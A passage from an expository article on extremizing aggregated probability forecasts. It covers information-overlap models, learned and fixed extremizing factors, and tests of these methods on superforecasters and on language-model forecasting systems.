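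Take again the forecasts 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, whose average probit score is 0.602, and suppose that each person uses 30% of the evidence.

| Overlap λ | Effective number g | Share recovered gδ | Extremizing factor (probit scale) | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 0.35 | 1.19 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.45 | 1.69 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 0.64 | 3.00 | 0.96 |

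With an overlap of 0.2, the aggregate is higher than all three forecasts, which is impossible for an average. The spread from 0.76 to 0.96 is almost as wide as the spread from 0.76 to 0.98 produced by the range of factors fitted to past tournament questions. Differences in overlap alone could therefore make the best factor vary greatly between groups, although the fitted range does not prove that they do.

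The extremizing factor depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, as well as on the total amount. If two people both use the same 60% of the evidence, each forecast already contains everything the pair knows, so the forecasts are identical and need no extremizing. If each uses a separate 30%, the pair still holds 60% between them, but each forecast contains only half of that, and the factor is 2.65.

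### Estimating the overlap without outcomes

Unlike the logit aggregator, the symmetric formula needs no record of past outcomes, because the forecasts give some evidence about δ and λ. Better-informed people tend to give forecasts further from 0.5, and people who share most of their information tend to give similar forecasts. In the table, for example, an overlap of 0.8 is hard to reconcile with the forecasts, because the gap between 0.5 and 0.9 would be about three times the standard deviation of the difference between two such forecasters.

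Satopää and colleagues estimate δ and λ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that would have made the observed forecasts most probable. For forecasts of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, this gives a δ of about 0.39, an overlap of about 0.35 and an aggregate forecast of 0.93.

Three forecasts are very little data, and the aggregate can even fall when one of them rises. If the most sceptical of the three people says 0.6 instead of 0.5, the aggregate falls from 0.93 to 0.87, and if she says 0.7, it falls to 0.85. Raising her forecast raises the average, but it also makes the three forecasts more alike, so the estimated overlap increases and the extremizing factor drops from 2.47 to 1.32. If she said 0.5 only through carelessness, the method would treat her error as independent information.

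The opposite problem occurs when everyone gives the same number, because the estimated overlap is then 1 and the formula does not extremize at all. If two people each say 2/3 after separate coin flips, the formula gives 2/3 instead of 4/5.

Adding forecasters gives a better measure of how much they differ, but a single event still has only one average forecast. That average may be far from 0.5 because the group knows a lot or because the shared evidence happened to be one-sided. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues therefore require forecasts of at least two related events when they estimate a separate overlap for every pair. The 2016 procedure also restricts the overlap λ too tightly for groups of three or more. It requires three people who each use half the evidence to have an overlap of at least 0.5. But if the evidence consists of six equal parts, and the three people use parts 1, 2 and 3,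 parts 3, 4 and 5, and parts 5, 6 and 1, any two of them share only a third of what each uses.

It is also hard to judge from outside how much forecasters' information overlaps, because the model depends on the information they use, which is harder to observe than the information they have access to. At a livestock show in Plymouth in 1906, nearly 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their average was 1,197 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. Satopää explains in the INSEAD article that the average needed no correction because everyone had the same access to the ox and so used the same information. Yet he and his co-authors treat 416 students' guesses of people's weights from a single set of photographs as resting on different information, since each student may have looked at different features.

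### Why expert teams need little extremizing

For a fixed overlap, the factor rises with δ, so better-informed groups should need more extremizing. That seems to contradict experience. The Good Judgment Project chose its superforecasters each year from the top 1% of participants, and when they worked in teams, their forecasts often needed little or no extremizing.

δ and λ usually rise together, which resolves the conflict. With three forecasters and an overlap of 0.8, raising δ from 0.3 to 0.6 increases the factor from 1.19 to 1.32. If the overlap also rises to 0.95, the factor falls to 1.06. Team members share articles and arguments, so each forecast already contains most of what the team knows. Even without sharing, very well-informed people can hardly avoid having information in common. Two people who each use 80% of the evidence must have at least 60% of it in common, which is three-quarters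 of what each uses.

The same reasoning fits the dynamic model's finding that the people who rated themselves most expert were the least underconfident, but it is an explanation after the fact. Satopää and colleagues inferred that the superforecasters' information overlapped heavily from what was known about the teams, without measuring the overlap. They then showed that forecasts with such a high overlap would need little extremizing under the model. A team whose members gave somewhat overconfident forecasts would also need little extremizing.

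### What the model assumes about forecasters

Overconfidence matters because the model assumes that every forecaster is calibrated. Overconfident forecasters give probabilities further from 0.5. The formula treats that distance as a sign of knowledge, so it may extremize more when it should extremize less. Satopää and colleagues argue that calibration is to some degree self-fulfilling when sophisticated forecasters face a scoring rule that rewards honesty. They acknowledge that competition for rank, such as for a place on the tournament's leader board of the 20 best scores, can destroy the incentive to be honest. Someone who wants to finish first may do better by giving a bolder forecast than they believe.

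The shared prior is another demanding assumption, which the 2015 paper calls substantive. It requires people who use the same information to reach the same probability. If two analysts hear the same speech and disagree about what it implies, the model can only treat them as having used different parts of it. One could in principle give each forecaster a separate way of interpreting evidence, but identifying those ways is hardly possible in practice.

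The 2016 formula also sets the prior at 0.5, meaning that a person with no information would consider yes and no equally likely. This can move the correction in the wrong direction. Suppose a type of event happens 20% of the time, and three people, each with a separate piece of evidence as in the coin example, all say 0.3. Each piece multiplies the odds by about 1.7, from 1:4 to 3:7, and all three together raise them to about 1.26:1, a probability of 0.56. Extremizing away from 0.5 would push the aggregate below 0.3. Satopää and colleagues left other priors to future work, and their 2015 version allows them by changing the total that the evidence must exceed for the event to happen.

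## Choosing how far to extremize

The person combining forecasts can rarely tell how much information the forecasters share, so the choice of method depends on the available data. One can learn an extremizing factor from resolved questions that similar forecasters answered. If there are forecasts of many events but no outcomes, one can instead estimate how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Without either kind of data, one has to average the forecasts or use a fixed factor taken from elsewhere.

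### Learning a factor from resolved questions

A learned extremizing factor corrects an average forecast that is too bold or, for whatever reason, too cautious, so it is the best default for anyone with enough resolved questions to estimate it.

Satopää and Ungar used simulations to study how much a single extremizing factor can improve an average forecast. Five simulated forecasters predicted a quantity, each using between 12% and 20% of the available information. In the first simulation, none of their information overlapped, so together they had 80% of the total. The best weighted average of their forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.70. A factor learned from 10,000 past cases multiplied the average's distance from the overall mean by 5.01, which cut the error to 0.20, almost exactly the lowest possible. In the second simulation, all five shared the same 12%, so together they had only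 32% of the total. The learned factor was then 1.30 and reduced the error only from 0.79 to 0.78, although the lowest possible error was 0.68.

The second result was poor because extremizing an average cannot remove repeated copies of shared information. One of the five forecasters knew only the shared 12%. The best aggregate adds up the other four forecasts and subtracts hers three times, which leaves one copy of the shared information, but a weighted average never subtracts a forecast. Learned factors therefore work best when forecasters know different things, and leave more room for improvement when every forecast relies on the same news.

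A learned extremizing factor fails when the forecasters or questions differ from those it was fitted to, for example when a factor fitted to scattered volunteers is applied to a close-knit team. The simplest check is to test the factor on resolved questions left out of the fitting. If events given a 90% probability after extremizing happen only 80% of the time, the factor is too large. If the factor changes greatly when a few questions are dropped from the data, there are too few questions to trust it.

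Extremizing also requires choosing the point to move the forecast away from, since the base rate may not be 0.5. Satopää and Ungar's procedure estimates this point together with the extremizing factor.

### Estimating overlap without outcomes

In their 2016 paper, Satopää and colleagues tried the overlap formula on forecasts by 44 superforecasters in the tournament's second year. The forecasts covered 123 possible events, such as France withdrawing at least 500 troops from Mali before 10 April 2013, and 23 of them happened. Between 17 and 34 people forecast each event. The researchers combined the forecasts one event at a time, without using outcomes or forecasts of other events.

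| Aggregate | Mean Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.132 | 0.026 | 0.045 |
| Average log odds | 0.128 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Average probit score | 0.128 | 0.023 | 0.047 |
| Overlap formula | 0.123 | 0.020 | 0.049 |

Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not, so higher is better. Apart from rounding, the Brier score equals 0.152 plus the calibration error minus the resolution. Giving every event a 19% chance, the share of events that happened, would score 0.152. The overlap formula had the lowest calibration error and the highest resolution.

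Satopää and colleagues present this as a demonstration, and it cannot support much more. The formula's lead over the average probit score is only 0.005 on 123 events, and they do not estimate how much of that could be chance. They left out learned extremizing rules, which need past outcomes, and did not try a fixed factor. Since more than four-fifths of the events did not happen, pushing low averages closer to 0 might have produced a similar gain. The test therefore does not show whether estimating the overlap helped or whether any moderate extremizing would have done as well.

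In *Partial Information Framework*, Satopää and colleagues instead used forecasts of many events to estimate a separate share of information for each person and a separate overlap for each pair, or 5,050 estimates for 100 forecasters. They estimated a person's share from how much her forecasts varied between questions, and a pair's overlap from how closely the two people's forecasts moved together.

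With few questions, the raw estimates can be impossible, for example by implying that people hold more separate information than exists. The researchers replaced such estimates with the closest set that is possible. They also limited how much small estimation errors could affect the aggregate. To choose that limit, they treated each forecaster's forecast in turn as the unknown outcome and checked how well the other forecasts predicted it.

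They tested the method on random groups of 5 to 65 people drawn from the 100 most active forecasters in the second year. They compared its root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the Brier score, with that of the average log odds, the best of the four simple rules they tried. The new method's error was about 2% lower for forecasts made 90 to 120 days before a question's expected closing date, 17% lower at 60 to 90 days, and 21% lower at 30 to 60 days. A 21% reduction corresponds to a Brier score about 38% lower. The simple rules stopped improving at about 30 forecasters, while the new method kept improving up to 65.

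Satopää and colleagues suggest that little useful information existed months in advance, and that some people later learned things that others did not. The later periods also had more complete data, with 51% of forecasts missing in the first period and 42% in the last. The estimated shares of information fit what the researchers knew about the forecasters. Superforecasters averaged 0.80, people in ordinary teams 0.50 and people working alone 0.47. This only partly confirms the estimates, because the method would also give a high share to someone who was merely overconfident.

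The same approach beat the mean and the median on the 416 students' guesses of 20 people's weights when groups had more than 10 students, although the estimated differences in information were small. It did worse with groups of 10, apparently because 10 guesses were too few to estimate the starting point for each person's weight.

Neither paper compares estimating overlaps with learning an extremizing factor from outcomes. Satopää and Ungar call the two approaches complementary, since estimating a full set of overlaps requires no outcomes but involves thousands of parameters when the group is large.

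The main objection to estimating overlap this way is that forecasts also differ because of noise, not just because people know different things. Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers addressed this in *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), which uses outcomes to separate these three influences. They found that training, teamwork and the selection of talented forecasters all improved accuracy partly by reducing noise. Some of the variation that the overlap methods treat as knowledge is therefore probably noise. *Partial Information Framework* allows for correcting biased forecasts before combining them, but the correction requires either data on past outcomes or an assumption about how forecasts relate to outcomes.

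Even without outcomes, one can look for signs of extremizing too much or too little. If removing one erratic person changes the aggregate greatly, the method may be extremizing too much by treating carelessness as private information. One can also measure noise by asking people the same question twice within a short time and seeing how much their answers change without any news. An aggregate that varies less between questions than the best-informed person's forecasts is extremized too little. Satopää and Ungar proved that the best aggregate of calibrated forecasts varies at least as much as each forecast in it, so such an aggregate must be leaving information unused.

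An organiser who can still question the forecasters can ask the additional questions that Frongillo and colleagues proposed in 2025 instead of relying on such indirect signs.

### Averaging or using a fixed factor

Someone with a handful of forecasts and no history can't reliably estimate how far to extremize. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for a rule that performs reasonably well however the experts' information overlaps. They measured how much a rule reduces squared error compared with reporting the prior mean, the best estimate before hearing any expert. They compared that reduction with the reduction possible with all the experts' information.

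Some restriction on the overlap is necessary. Suppose two people each see a different toss of a fair coin and forecast whether the two tosses differ. Each person says 0.5, whatever they see. Together they know the answer, but no rule can recover it from two forecasts of 0.5. Neyman and Roughgarden exclude such cases by assuming "projective substitutes", which roughly means that an additional expert's information adds less the more information one already has.

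Under this condition, trusting one of five experts at random guarantees 20% of the possible improvement, and the simple average guarantees 34%. If the prior mean is known, moving the average away from it by a suitable factor guarantees 41%. The factor approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. If the prior mean is unknown, no rule can guarantee substantially more than the simple average does, so someone with neither past outcomes nor a reasonable base rate has good reason to leave the average alone.

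The guarantee also assumes that each expert reports the correct expectation given what he or she knows. It applies to moving the simple average in a straight line away from the prior mean, not to multiplying log odds by √3. If the average is 0.30 and the base rate is 0.20, the straight-line rule raises the forecast to 0.37, while multiplying the log odds lowers it to 0.19. With an average of 0.70 and the same base rate, however, the straight-line rule gives 1.07, which one would have to reduce to below 1.

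A fixed factor can move a forecast in the wrong direction even when the base rate is 0.5. Suppose two people see the same public report, which raises the odds of an event from 1:1 to 8:1, and each also has a separate private reason to halve them. Both say 4:1, or 0.80. But combining all the evidence gives 2:1, or 0.67, so the average should become less extreme. If the report had doubled the odds, and each private reason had doubled them again, both people would still say 0.80, but the right aggregate would be 0.89.

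In *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2022), Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues call the first kind of correction antiextremizing and find it necessary more often when the forecasts lie on both sides of the base rate. A fixed factor above 1 can never make this correction, so at best it helps on average. Jaime Sevilla's 2021 comparison of methods on resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus found that extremized averages scored better than plain ones, which is some support for using a moderate factor with a group much like that site's users.

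### Fixed factors and language models

Language models are useful for testing fixed factors because researchers can run the same model on the same question many times. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) described a system in which ten copies of a model each search the news and give a probability. A supervising model then investigates their disagreements, and the system multiplies the log odds of the resulting probability by √3.

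Their main comparison with people used 498 questions from ForecastBench, a collection of yes-or-no questions drawn from prediction markets and public datasets. The human benchmark for each question was the median forecast of about eight superforecasters.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.1110 |
| Mean of ten runs, rescaling learned on other questions | 0.1104 |
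| Mean of ten runs, log odds × √3 | 0.1076 |
| Mean of ten runs, rescaling learned on the same set of questions | 0.1071 |

Rescaling moved the system from slightly behind the superforecasters to slightly ahead, though the final difference was not statistically significant. Exactly how much rescaling contributed is uncertain, because Alur and colleagues report the same score, 0.1076, for the rescaled mean and for the whole system, whose supervising model had already reached 0.1125 without rescaling. The result did not extend to harder questions. On 1,610 forecasts of events traded in busy prediction markets, the complete system scored 0.1258, worse than the market price's 0.1106.

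Learned rescaling worked better when past questions resembled the new ones. When the researchers learned it from the same set of questions, leaving out the one being predicted each time, it improved the score by 0.0069. Rescaling learned from a different set improved the score by only 0.0036, less than the fixed factor did.

A year later, the same fixed factor made forecasts worse. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 newer ForecastBench questions. Multiplying its log odds by √3 worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542, while averaging ten runs improved it to 0.1417. They did not test whether the worsening could be due to chance. The two studies also used different models, instructions and questions, so comparing them doesn't show why the result reversed.

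Alur and colleagues averaged ten runs before rescaling, while Yuan and colleagues' formula applies the factor to single runs, although one passage in their appendix calls the inputs ensemble means. Rescaling a single run also magnifies its random error. If the right probability is 0.70, two runs that miss it by one unit of log odds in opposite directions give 0.86 and 0.46. Their errors add 0.042 to the expected Brier score, on average. Multiplying their log odds by √3 gives 0.96 and 0.43 and raises the added error to 0.069. Averaging the log odds first would have cancelled the errors. The Good Judgment Project had the same problem when it extremized individual forecasts before averaging them.

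It is less clear whether repeated runs also draw on different information. The AIA Forecaster chooses its searches separately in each run, so one run may find an article that another misses. But all the runs rely on the same training and search tools, so their information probably overlaps far more than that of ten people who have different jobs and read different newspapers. Averaging helps whether or not the runs' information differs, so its benefit does not settle the question.

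The supervising models offer a little more evidence about how much the runs' information differed. If it differed a lot, a model that read all their reasoning should gain a lot from combining it. A supervisor that only read the ten forecasts and their reasoning scored 0.1168, worse than the forecasts' plain mean. The supervisor that could also run new searches scored 0.1125, a small improvement that may come from the extra searches. Yuan and colleagues had more success with a model they trained to revise a forecast after reading the reasoning from ten runs. It scored 0.1382, against 0.1417 for the plain average, but it had also learned from the outcomes of past questions.

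The most likely explanation, which neither study tests directly, is that repeated runs differ mostly in noise and share a tendency to hedge. Alur and colleagues observed such hedging and suspect it comes from training on human feedback. If so, averaging removes the noise, and the extremizing factor then corrects the shared bias, much as in the logit aggregator. The size of that bias would depend on the model and its instructions. Yuan and colleagues, for example, told GPT-5.1 that its score would penalize overconfidence. Anyone combining model forecasts should therefore average several runs first, and extremize the result only if resolved questions show that the model is still too cautious.
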